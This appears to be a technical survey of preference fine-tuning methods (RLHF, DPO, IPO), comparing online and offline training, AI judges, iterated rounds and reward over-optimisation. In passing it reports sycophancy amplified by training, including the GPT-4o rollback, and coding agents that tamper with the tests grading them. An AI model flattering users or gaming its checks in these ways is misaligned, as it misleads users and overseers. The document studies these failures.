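Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept the IPO loss and changed the source of the pairs in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used four public datasets: Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and votes from Chatbot Arena. An 11-billion-parameter model relabelled all the pairs in place of human judges. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. The online runs used the labels to train a preference model of the same size, which reads two answers and predicts the chance that the first is better. This model then judged pairs of answers that the policy wrote during training.

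The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the reference model, using the 11-billion-parameter model as the final judge. At the same divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. The offline runs even had an advantage in tuning, because the researchers tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for them but only one setting online. (The paper prints IPO's target margin as β/2. It also describes a larger β as a stronger penalty, which fits the usual 1/(2β), so this is probably a misprint.)

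This gap needs explaining, because both kinds of run started from the same labelled pairs. Tang and colleagues tested five explanations.

One possible explanation for the advantage of online training was that it covers a wider range of answers. To test this, the researchers saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy did little better than the ordinary offline policies, except on the Chatbot Arena data. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. The order mattered because the online policy had trained on each answer at about the time when it was likely to generate it.

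Another possible explanation was that the offline datasets contained poor answers. To test this, the researchers used a fully trained online policy, which won most of its comparisons, to generate both answers in every pair. Offline training on these strong answers barely improved on the supervised model. The IPO loss may explain why, since it compares the two answers only with each other. A preference between two excellent answers doesn't indicate that both are better than what the policy currently writes.

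The third explanation was that preference models are better than policies at telling good answers from bad. Preference models did pick the better answer in about 70% to 90% of the training pairs, while offline policies, judged by their implicit rewards, peaked at about 70%. But this accuracy didn't predict how well a policy wrote. The online policies did no better than chance on the same pairs and still wrote better answers than the offline ones.

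To test whether pairwise losses caused the gap between online and offline training, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the better of two answers. The gap remained on most datasets, but shuffled online data now worked about as well as online training. Which answers the data covers therefore seems to explain more of the gap when a loss only raises probabilities than when it also lowers them.

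Finally, the researchers increased the policy's size to 3 and then 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly and did not close. On two of three tasks, training on the shuffled online data caught up with online training faster.

Offline training improved most reliably when the supervised model it started from had written at least one answer in each pair. Widening the quality gap between the two answers didn't help by itself. So a developer who can't run online training can still gain from collecting pairs close to what the starting model writes.

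The policies were small, and the set-up may make online training look better than it is. The preference model and the final judge came from the same family of models, so the preference model may have matched that judge's preferences more easily than it would have matched people's.

### What a strong judge adds

Guo and colleagues compared online and offline versions of DPO, IPO and SLiC, a direct method whose loss falls to zero once the margin is wide enough. They trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in its family. In the online runs, the much larger PaLM 2-L judged each pair of answers as the policy generated it. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results to prevent a bias towards whichever answer came first. The offline runs used existing human labels. Human raters compared the online and offline versions on Reddit summaries and scored them from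 1 to 5.

| Loss | Raters preferred online | Raters preferred offline | Quality, online | Quality, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64% | 8% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| IPO | 65% | 4% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| SLiC | 71% | 2% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Switching from offline to online data raised quality by 0.49 to 0.91 points. The choice of loss changed it by at most 0.11 points online and 0.53 offline, so the loss mattered mainly when the data were fixed. Raters also preferred online DPO to offline DPO, by 59% to 20% on Anthropic's helpfulness task and 60% to 4% on its harmlessness task.

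The IPO scores are hard to reconcile with IPO's formula. Guo and colleagues set β to 1 for IPO, which means the best policy can't raise the odds of one answer over another by more than a factor of e, or about 2.7. A shift that small should hardly be noticeable in whole summaries. The code may have averaged log-probabilities over tokens, as Hugging Face's does, in which case the penalty was much weaker.

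In this experiment, online training also replaced human judges with PaLM 2-L. When Guo and colleagues varied the judge's size, much of online training's advantage turned out to come from using a large judge. With Gemini Pro as the evaluator, online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time when PaLM 2-L had judged the training pairs, 47% with the smaller PaLM 2-S, and 36% with PaLM 2-XS, which is the same size as the policy. Human raters saw a smaller gap with the XS judge, scoring that policy 3.41 and offline DPO 3.46, so training on fresh answers labelled by a weak judge worked no better than training on old answers labelled by people.

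In a further run that held the timing fixed, Guo and colleagues trained online DPO with the frozen reward model from their RLAIF run (RLHF with AI labels in place of human ones). This version beat RLAIF, so DPO did better than reinforcement learning with the same reward model. But it won less than 30% of comparisons with the version of online DPO in which PaLM 2-L compared the answers directly during training. One likely reason is that a reward model fitted to earlier answers becomes less reliable as the policy changes, while a large general model depends less on having seen similar answers.

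AI judges make online training practical. Guo and colleagues saw behaviour change after about 2,000 steps, which used about 256,000 samples, far more than people could label during training. PaLM 2-L's labels matched human labels between 69% and 73% of the time, which is close to how often people agree with one another. Developers can also change what the judge rewards by rewriting its instructions. When the researchers instructed the judge to favour "helpful and very short" answers, the trained model's average answer length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and its quality score fell from 4.08 to 3.26, just above the supervised model's 3.19.

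The judge's biases also carry over to the trained model. Models trained with online DPO wrote noticeably longer summaries than those trained with the other methods, and both human and AI judges tend to favour length. Online DPO still scored higher when the researchers compared summaries of similar length, so length doesn't account for the whole gain.

An AI judge can also score each answer instead of choosing between two. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Direct Advantage Regression* that these scores agreed with human judgements more often than AI choices did. Their method uses the scores to weight supervised fine-tuning on fresh answers. They report better results than both online RLHF and the online AI feedback of Guo and colleagues, using GPT-4 Turbo and MT-Bench for evaluation. They changed the loss as well as the type of feedback, so we can't tell which change improved the results.

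### When fresh answers are worth the cost

Fresh answers help most when the reference model seldom writes the best answers. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, showed this with tasks where they knew the true reward because it depended only on the answer's length. In one task, shorter was always better, and the ideal answer was very unlike the reference model's. In another, the ideal length was 203 tokens, the average in the data.

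The researchers trained with PPO and had the policy write between 64 and 256 answers before training on them. With larger batches, later steps used staler answers. When the reward favored shorter answers, training on fresher ones reduced length faster and further. When the ideal length was already typical, freshness made almost no difference. Freshness made the most difference in a third task, where shorter was again better but 95% of the preference data came from artificially shortened answers that the reference model would rarely write. Fresher answers also raised the reward when a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained with REINFORCE on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions.

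Supervised models that already behave well gain little from online training in some experiments and a lot in others. This may be partly because some models only need to give their usual good answers more often, which they can learn from old preference pairs. A model that has to learn unfamiliar answers will produce outputs during training that the old pairs don't cover.

Tajwar and colleagues also separate the benefit of training on fresh answers from the benefit of lowering the probability of bad ones. DPO and IPO lower that probability even when they run offline, while supervised training on preferred answers doesn't. Both features helped, especially when the reference model rarely produced good answers. The researchers report that the benefits add to each other, so the loss still matters when the data are fresh.

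Semi-online training falls between offline and fully online training. The policy generates a batch of answers, trains on it for several steps and then generates another, which saves time because it doesn't have to generate new answers after every step. Tang and colleagues found that results held steady when they shuffled the online data slightly and dropped only when they shuffled it a lot. In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, PPO did about as well with eight passes over each sample as with one. Supervised training on the best of several samples improved with a second pass but got worse with many, probably because it has no equivalent of PPO's clip and kept pulling the policy back towards its older answers. The data therefore don't have to come from the latest policy, but how old they can be depends on the algorithm.

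More recent comparisons suggest that online training is not enough on its own. Two of the three online methods in Li's 2026 experiments did worse than offline DPO, and when Spangher and colleagues ran both DPO and PPO online in 2025, DPO scored about ten points higher.

### Why fresh answers help

A reward model can't add information that the labels don't contain, so if offline DPO and RLHF are trained on the same preference pairs, the advantage of RLHF must come from how it uses them.

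One explanation is coverage, meaning how much of what a policy might write appears in the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses coverage to analyse preference training. An offline loss doesn't constrain answers outside its pairs, whereas in online training both the judge and the KL penalty can act on any odd answer that the policy starts to produce more often. Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of one in a million and the policy raises it to 50%, scaling everything else down equally. The KL divergence reaches about 6.2, which lowers the reward by 0.62 when β is 0.1. An offline loss that never includes the answer stays the same. Online training still needs the judge to score the policy's answers correctly, but the penalty keeps most of those answers near the reference model.

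Tang and colleagues' shuffled-data experiment rules out a simple version of this explanation, in which a wide range of answers is enough. A policy trained on the shuffled data did badly even though the data had the same coverage as the online run. But those pairs came from a different policy. The new policy developed its own tendencies in a different order, and the saved pairs may not have covered its mistakes. A policy may therefore still need pairs covering the answers that it is itself starting to favour.

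The other explanation, which Swamy and colleagues argued for in 2025, is that judging responses can be easier to learn than generating them. In that case, a modest number of preference pairs may be enough to train a good reward model but not a good policy. RLHF trains the reward model first, then trains the policy against it for as long as necessary. Offline DPO has to train the policy directly on the pairs, and many policies that fit the pairs equally well generate bad responses.

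Several results support the premise. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, preference models judged answers more accurately than policies of the same size, including answers from the online run, although the preference models became less accurate as the policy drifted. Shi and colleagues' separate reward models had a similar advantage. Guo and colleagues describe judging as simpler than generating answers, and PaLM 2-XS judged well enough to improve models at least as large as itself. With PaLM 2-XS as the judge, a PaLM 2-XS model trained with online DPO beat the supervised model 82% of the time on summaries, and a larger PaLM 2-S model trained the same way won 77% of the time on helpfulness.

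However, online training with that XS judge produced summaries no better than offline DPO's. Judging may be easier than writing, but a poor judge still gives poor labels. If the argument is right, the benefit of online training should also shrink wherever judging is as hard as writing. As Guo and colleagues note, good answers are harder to tell apart than bad ones, so the judge's advantage could shrink as models improve. A more direct test would vary only the difficulty of judging, which none of these experiments did.

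The two explanations are compatible, because an accurate judge and fresh answers from the policy are each of little use without the other.

### Online IPO as play against itself

Training online changes IPO's objective, as well as how well IPO meets it. The original form of IPO rewards an answer for its average win rate against answers from the source of the training data. Online, that source is the current policy, so the policy has to beat its own answers.

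Calandriello and colleagues show that this amounts to a game between two players. Each player chooses a policy and receives the share of comparisons that its answers win, minus its own KL penalty and plus its opponent's. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Here both players choose the same policy, which satisfies

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp( P(y beats π) / β )

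where P(y beats π) is the chance that y beats an answer drawn from π itself. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The researchers prove that the policy at which online IPO's average update is zero is exactly this equilibrium, and that each update points, on average, in the same direction as the update for a player competing against a copy of itself.

Suppose three answers are equally likely under the reference model. Judges prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55%, and B to C 95%, so A narrowly beats both B and C. With β at 0.1, offline and online IPO produce policies that favor different answers.

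| Training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO on pairs drawn evenly from the three answers | 26% | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| Online IPO at its equilibrium | 54% | 41% | 5% |

Offline, B has the highest average win rate because it nearly always beats C. Online, the policy soon stops generating C, so beating C adds little to B's average and A has the highest win rate. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent these preferences. If A beat B 55% of the time and B beat C 95% of the time, the model would require A to beat C about 96% of the time.

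When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the RLHF optimum is still a point where online DPO's updates average to zero, so going online doesn't change the goal. But online DPO doesn't generally reach the game's equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues prove that, with only two possible answers, online DPO and online IPO have different solutions unless judges are evenly split.

Their online version also reduces IPO's problem with single labels. A trained preference model estimates the probability that one response in a pair beats the other, and the loss counts the pair in both orders, weighting each order by its probability. With β at 0.1, a 70% chance of winning gives a target margin of 2, compared with 5 for a single human label. The benefit depends on how accurate these probabilities are, and the preference model has to learn them from single labels.

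The researchers then compared several online methods on news summaries, using a 770-million-parameter policy and PaLM 2 as the evaluator. IPO beat DPO 61% of the time and a simple policy-gradient version of RLHF 79% of the time. DPO beat the same RLHF baseline 73% of the time. Every method generated its own training answers, so these gaps can't come from the difference between old and fresh data. The comparison with RLHF was uneven, though, because the researchers chose the best RLHF setting after 10,000 steps and fixed that version as the baseline. They then chose the version of each other method that did best against that baseline, from runs of up to 30,000 steps. RLHF also used a reward model, while the direct methods used a preference model.

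Calandriello and colleagues also propose IPO-MD, which samples answers from a blend of the current policy and the reference model. IPO-MD lost 51.5% of its comparisons with online IPO, a gap well within the variation between runs, so sampling slightly off-policy did no clear harm.

### What happens when training repeats

The choice of whose answers to compare can change IPO's ranking even without repeated training. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that for any given set of preferences with an answer like A, some way of sampling answers makes IPO rank that answer first, but no single way does so in every case. In the example, if 90% of the sampled answers are A and the rest are split evenly, A leads with an average win rate of 50.5%, compared with 47.8% for B.

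When each answer has a consistent strength, as under the Bradley–Terry model, IPO ranks answers correctly however they are sampled, but the sampling affects how strongly the policy favours the best ones. In the earlier example of two good answers among many weak ones, IPO made the better one only 1.5 times as likely as the other. If the samples instead come from a policy that writes only the two good answers, and the better one wins 84% of the time, their average win rates differ by 0.34 and the better one becomes about 30 times as likely. Fresh samples therefore help IPO distinguish between good answers, but they also reduce variety because the policy favours the better one more strongly.

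Training in rounds can amplify this. Chen, He and colleagues study training in which each round takes IPO to its optimum and the resulting policy helps write the next round's answers. The policy may also become part of the next reference model, an option that widely used training software supports. In the earlier example, where 70% of judges prefer the first of two answers, one round with β at 0.1 gives that answer 88%. If every round uses the original reference model, the figure stays at 88%. If each round's policy becomes the next reference model, the margin grows by 2 every round, and the preferred answer reaches 98% after two rounds and 99.8% after three, even though the share of judges who prefer it is still 70%. The KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves within each round, but it no longer limits the total distance from the original reference model.

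When preferences are cyclic, training may never settle. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time, and the reference model favours none of them. The equilibrium is an even split. But if the policy drifts towards A, it faces mostly A in the next round. C does best against A, so training overshoots towards C and then towards B. If the policy writes all the answers and the reference model stays fixed, the formulas in the paper imply that the even split is unstable when β is below about 0.17, so a policy that starts near it keeps circling. When β is above about 0.26, the process settles from any starting point. Drawing half of the answers from a fixed source halves both thresholds. Replacing the reference model every round makes the even split unstable at any β.

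This doesn't contradict the result of Calandriello and colleagues. They identify the point where online IPO would settle, while Chen, He and colleagues ask whether full rounds of training reach it. Smaller updates are more likely to get there. With 80% preferences and β at 0.1, a policy near the even split would settle if each round took it less than halfway to that round's optimum, measured in log-probabilities. Online training that takes one small step per batch is closer to this case than to a series of complete rounds.

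To see how common the two problems might be, the researchers built preference tables from human ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, with four answers per prompt. After filtering, 4,924 tables had a consistent order and 118 had cycles. Even these few cycles may overstate the problem, because the researchers compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness, so different pairs could be judged on different qualities. They applied the update formula 3,000 times to each table. On the cyclic tables, the policy swung more widely on average when β was lower, when more of the answers came from the current policy, or when the reference model followed the policy more closely. On the consistent tables, the same changes pushed almost all the probability onto one answer.

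These experiments included no language model training, and real networks share what they learn across prompts and seldom reach the optimum in each round. The arithmetic is still a reason for developers to keep a fixed reference model when they train in rounds. Mixing in varied answers from elsewhere can stop a policy from cycling between answers, but it can't by itself prevent the policy from concentrating on one answer when the reference model closely follows the policy, because each round adds to the preference left by the last.

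## Which methods over-optimise their reward

RLHF, DPO and IPO all over-optimise if training goes far enough, with answers improving at first and then getting worse. Researchers measured this pattern for RLHF in 2022 and found a similar one for DPO and IPO in 2024. IPO over-optimised less than DPO, though part of the difference probably comes from the way β works in its loss. Coding agents that tamper with the automatic tests grading them are a separate problem, because their reward comes from a program rather than a model of people's preferences.

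### A reward model in place of the judges

Finding the point where answers start to get worse requires measuring their true quality many times during training, which is too expensive to do with human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaces the judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the "gold" model, and treats its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with PPO. In most runs they set the KL penalty to zero, so the policy was not penalised for moving away from its starting point.

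The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. This formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R is the gain in gold reward. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, so this β is not the weight on the KL penalty.

Under the formula, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The entire gain is lost once d is e times larger, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times larger. If α is three times β, for example, the gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 55 and returns to its starting value at about 403.

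Larger proxies over-optimised less. Gao and colleagues could use the same α for proxies of every size, while the fitted β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. With α at 1, even lowering β from 0.33 to 0.30 roughly doubles the divergence at the peak and raises the peak by about a quarter. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, since proxies trained on fewer did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a clear improvement, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one.

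A larger policy didn't over-optimise sooner. The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same divergence as that of the 1.2-billion one, although the larger policy gained less from training because it started with a higher score.

Gao and colleagues separate random noise in the proxy from its errors on answers unlike any it learned from, such as answers far longer than those in its training data. If the noise varies as much between answers as true quality does, only half of any gain in the proxy's score is real. Under simple assumptions, then, noise alone would shrink the gain in the gold score but never make that score fall. They attribute the fall mostly to the second kind of error.

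The KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues compare its effect to stopping training early, and warn that the result may depend on their settings. They also found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, to achieve the same gain. KL divergence includes changes to the policy that are unrelated to the reward, so comparing two training methods at equal KL is only roughly fair.

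### How far the comparisons let a policy go

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the useful distance depends on the amount of preference data. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. If a policy may move by at most K in KL divergence and the data contain M comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

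s × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data are the limit and moving further can only do harm. The limit grows very slowly. Ten times as many comparisons justify at most 2.3 more units of divergence.

Comparisons can identify good answers only among those they cover. More comparisons therefore lead to a better best answer, but each doubling adds less than the one before, just as each doubling of a crowd adds less to the height of its tallest person.

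In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of them. For the smallest proxy, the highest true reward reached was almost perfectly proportional to the square root of log M (R² of 0.992). A straight line in M fitted badly (0.571), but log M without the square root fitted nearly as well (0.990), so the results are much better evidence for slow growth than for this exact formula.

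They also picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, or reweighted those answers by the proxy's score, instead of training a policy. Best-of-8,192 sampling corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 8. PPO uses far more divergence for the same gain, so a developer can't take its KL limit directly from this formula. The general advice that the limit should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data is more likely to apply to PPO.

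New comparisons on the policy's own answers should extend the limit faster. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of training a new reward model partway through, assuming α and β stay the same in every round and the distances d add up. With k rounds, the gold reward at a given d rises by β × d × log k, which moves the peak k times as far out and makes it k times as high. They did not test the prediction and expect it to fail when the rounds become very short, but it agrees with earlier RLHF work that had argued for fresh labels from experience.

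### DPO, IPO and SLiC side by side

DPO and IPO have no separate reward model to exploit, so it isn't obvious that they should over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), a team that included two of DPO's inventors, tested whether they do.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" (Rafailov et al., 2024) compares three losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC, on Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with seven values of β for each loss at each size. After supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summarisation, the models were trained for one pass over 92,000 pairs of summaries. GPT-4 Turbo compared their summaries with human-written ones for 256 unseen posts, at four points during training and at the end.

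With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as β decreased and the policies moved further from the reference model. The same pattern appeared within single runs. Under loose penalties, most models did best after about 25% of the data, or 23,000 pairs, then got worse while their KL divergence kept rising. The researchers checked only a few points in each run, so the true peak may have come somewhat earlier or later. It still came before the model had seen any pair twice, whereas overfitting usually sets in when a model trains on the same examples repeatedly.

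The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, did much worse than the two larger ones. At the same β, it drifted much further from the reference model, and it began to over-optimise almost at once with every loss.

Gao and colleagues' formula also fitted these curves, with GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula. The result therefore confirms that win rates rise and then fall, but it doesn't show that this formula is the right description of the curve.

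The decline was not visible in the usual training statistics. For models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with newer models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then fell sharply, and stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best model.

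### Why a method without a reward model over-optimises

DPO's policy contains an implicit reward, which can be wrong in the same way as a separate one. In RLHF, a wrong score affects the policy only after the policy has generated the answer and been trained on the score. In DPO, the same parameters define the policy and the reward, so any error in the reward immediately affects what the model writes. Rafailov and colleagues trace much of the problem to answers outside the training data, because all three losses let the policy assign probability to them without penalty.

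They also suggest a reason why weak penalties make over-optimisation worse. One can read DPO as assigning a value to each partial answer, based on the tokens that could come next. With a large β, that value is close to an average over the tokens that the reference model would normally write. With a small β, which means a weak penalty, it is close to the value of the single best token, even if that token never appeared in the data and its value is a guess. Suppose a token has a 1% chance under the reference model and the implicit reward wrongly puts it 1 point above the rest. This mistake raises the value of the partial answer by 0.02 when β is 1 and by 0.54 when β is 0.1. The summarisation experiment doesn't test this theoretical reading directly, but the reading matches the pattern that over-optimisation appears first with weak penalties.

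### How much of IPO's advantage is real

DPO and SLiC behaved similarly, while IPO was less prone to over-optimise and ended with a lower KL divergence at the same β. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues take this as support for the original argument for IPO, that its bounded margin keeps the KL penalty effective.

The lower divergence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same β keeps an IPO policy closer to the reference model than it keeps a DPO policy. This is still true here, although the paper writes IPO's target margin as 1/β, twice the usual value. In the earlier example with 70% agreement and β at 0.1, the change raises IPO's margin from 2 to 4, which is still less than half of DPO's.

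IPO's flat curve at 6.9 billion parameters has a similar weakness. If IPO's runs stayed at low divergence, they may never have reached the region where DPO's win rate fell. IPO would then make it easier to stay below the divergence at which over-optimisation begins, without raising that threshold. That would still help a developer who wants a setting that reliably avoids over-optimisation. The smaller IPO models did over-optimise, so the IPO loss does not prevent it in general.

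The experiment has other limitations. Each win rate is based on 256 prompts, so its margin of error is about six percentage points. The experiment covers one main task, and a further check, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's dialogues, found the same pattern for DPO and SLiC but left out IPO. The experiment also has no online RLHF runs, so it can't be used to rank RLHF against the direct methods.

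### RLHF on the same task

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, partly filled that gap. They trained Pythia models of the same three sizes on the same summarisation task, using online RLHF with RLOO. Some runs used the usual KL penalty, while others replaced it with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many tokens and needs no reference model.

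The runs with a KL penalty stayed stable. At the same learning rate, the runs with an entropy bonus over-optimised quickly at every size. Lower learning rates prevented this in the smallest and largest models, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimised and never beat the supervised model it started from. The smallest model did about as well with the bonus set to zero, so the bonus doesn't seem to have helped where training was stable.

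This is compatible with the finding of Gao and colleagues that the KL penalty doesn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. A penalty that only stops the policy early will still prevent a collapse that would occur at a higher divergence. Stable runs at moderate settings therefore don't rule out that RLHF's gold score rises and then falls as divergence grows, as Gao and colleagues found when they removed the penalty.

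It remains unclear whether RLHF over-optimises later than DPO or IPO. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting once, used GPT-4o mini as the judge and always took the most likely next token. The 2024 experiment sampled at random, so the two sets of win rates are not comparable. The closest evidence is indirect. Tang and colleagues' online policies reached higher peaks than their offline ones, but both used the IPO loss.

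### Longer answers

Length is the best-known shortcut. In many preference datasets, people chose the longer answer more often than not. Rafailov and colleagues describe an earlier study by Park and colleagues, which found that DPO amplifies this bias. The models' answers kept getting longer during training, but their true win rate eventually stopped improving.

RLHF has the same weakness. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up, heavily optimised policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

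Rafailov and colleagues measured how much answer length alone explains the variation in DPO's implicit reward. Length explained the most in the weakest models and under the tightest KL limits. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL limit relies on the simplest features that separate good answers from bad ones, such as length.

Adding a length correction to DPO's objective did not remove the hump for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and may have made it worse. The corrected model did better when the comparison accounted for length, but at low divergence it won less often than the uncorrected one.

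The length correction removes only one shortcut. If judges also favour a confident tone, for example, the policy can still learn to overdo it. Length is also probably not the main cause of the decline, because models relied on it most when the KL limit was tight, while win rates fell when the limit was loose.

### Errors in the labels

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model's labels are correct by definition, but real labels can be wrong, and a method that fits them perfectly will also learn their mistakes. The clearest example is sycophancy, a tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that, in existing human preference data, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

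Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a slight bias of this kind grows during training. Take a prompt that contains a false claim, and let a be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with it. In the notation used for the three methods, the best RLHF policy changes that share by

a × (1 − a) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the answers that agree, m₀ is the same average over the answers that don't, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

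Suppose the reference model agrees with the false claim 30% of the time, and judges prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 55% of the time, which is a reward gap of only 0.2. With β at 1, the best policy agrees 34% of the time. With β at 0.1, it agrees 76% of the time, so a slight bias among the judges becomes the model's usual behaviour.

The exponential also gives great weight to extreme scores, so if a few agreeing answers have very high rewards, strong optimisation can increase sycophancy even when corrections score better on average. This risk is much lower for a model that almost never agrees with the false claim before optimisation, because a is close to zero and the change is therefore also close to zero.

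The analysis covers RLHF and best-of-n sampling, but the same calculation applies to the direct methods. Where DPO has the same best policy as RLHF, it would also reach 76%. IPO uses win rates as its reward, so the gap between 55% and 50% is a reward difference of only 0.05. With β at 0.1, its best policy agrees 41% of the time. IPO therefore reduces the bias at a given β but does not remove it, and with β at 0.01 its best policy agrees 98% of the time.

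Shapira and colleagues found that responses expressing agreement received higher rewards on a sizeable share of prompts in standard datasets. This difference in reward changed model behaviour in every configuration they examined.

The same pattern appeared in a commercial model in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o shortly after releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI blamed training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals, as Shapira and colleagues note. The episode shows that the problem can get past a large developer's checks, but it isn't evidence about which of the three methods is most vulnerable, since nobody trained the same model on the same feedback with DPO or IPO.

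Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising above the reference model's level, and prove that, of all policies that meet this condition, the resulting one is closest to the policy ordinary RLHF produces. To use the correction, a developer must be able to detect when an answer agrees with a false claim, and must know in advance to look for agreement.

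### Remedies for thin data

Most other remedies address a different problem, which is that the data cover some answers too thinly. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, describe two ways in which thin data mislead direct methods. A bad answer that appears only once may win its comparison by luck, and training then promotes it. Its chance of winning is 27% if its true reward is 1 point below its rival's. A good answer may also lose its only comparison, and training then suppresses something the reference model was already doing well.

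They prove that DPO and IPO can each make both errors. For a dataset of any size, they construct a problem with three answers and rewards between 0 and 1 in which the trained policy has at least a 10% chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best policy. Staying close to the reference model doesn't prevent this, because the policy can do badly without moving far. These are worst cases, built to make the methods fail, so they are weak evidence of how often the errors occur in practice.

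One remedy, χPO (Huang et al., 2024), strengthens the penalty by adding a term based on the χ² divergence, which penalises large increases in probability much more severely than KL does. Making an answer 1,000 times more likely than under the reference model requires an implicit reward of 6.9β (β × log 1,000) in DPO, but about 1,007β in χPO. χPO's guarantee against over-optimisation assumes that the reference model generated the answers in the data. Rashidinejad and Tian show that χPO can fail like the other methods when a different model generated them, which is common with public datasets.

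Their own method, POWER-DL, combines a more cautious objective with dynamic labels, which it adjusts during training so that pairs with untrustworthy evidence gradually stop affecting the policy. It scored up to 13.0 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 11.5 points higher on ArenaHard. It also kept or improved the models' accuracy on GSM8K, where DPO sometimes caused a large drop. The gains are substantial, but a final score can't show whether a model's quality peaked earlier in training.

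Barla and colleagues did track quality through training. Their method, PEPO, divides the preference pairs into parts and, for each part, trains a small DPO-style add-on to the model. It then gives each answer the lowest probability that any of the resulting policies assigns to it, and rescales these probabilities to sum to 100%. Suppose one policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, and another gives them 50%, 5% and 45%. The combined policy writes A 83% of the time, because only A has a high probability under both policies.

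With two or three policies, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, whereas DPO's fell. This is the most direct evidence that any of these remedies prevents the decline. A second comparison covers PEPO, χPO and a version of DPO that adds supervised training on the preferred answers, all trained on UltraFeedback. The figures are win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, with each method stopped at its best point.

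| Method | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1% | 87.2% |
| χPO | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| DPO with supervised training | 69.7% | 72.4% |

The comparison favours PEPO. Other models wrote UltraFeedback's answers, so the guarantees of the two methods compared with PEPO don't apply, and the researchers were testing their own method. PEPO also has practical drawbacks. It runs several policies for every answer and doesn't produce a single set of weights that developers could train further. Adding more policies eventually makes the results worse because each one is trained on less data.

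Ensembles have helped RLHF in a similar way, using several reward models instead of several policies. Barla and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found a benefit. But an ensemble detects an error only when its members disagree about it. If most of the labels favour agreement with the user, every reward model will learn to reward sycophancy, and the ensemble won't detect the error.

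## Probability lost by preferred answers and gained by unseen ones

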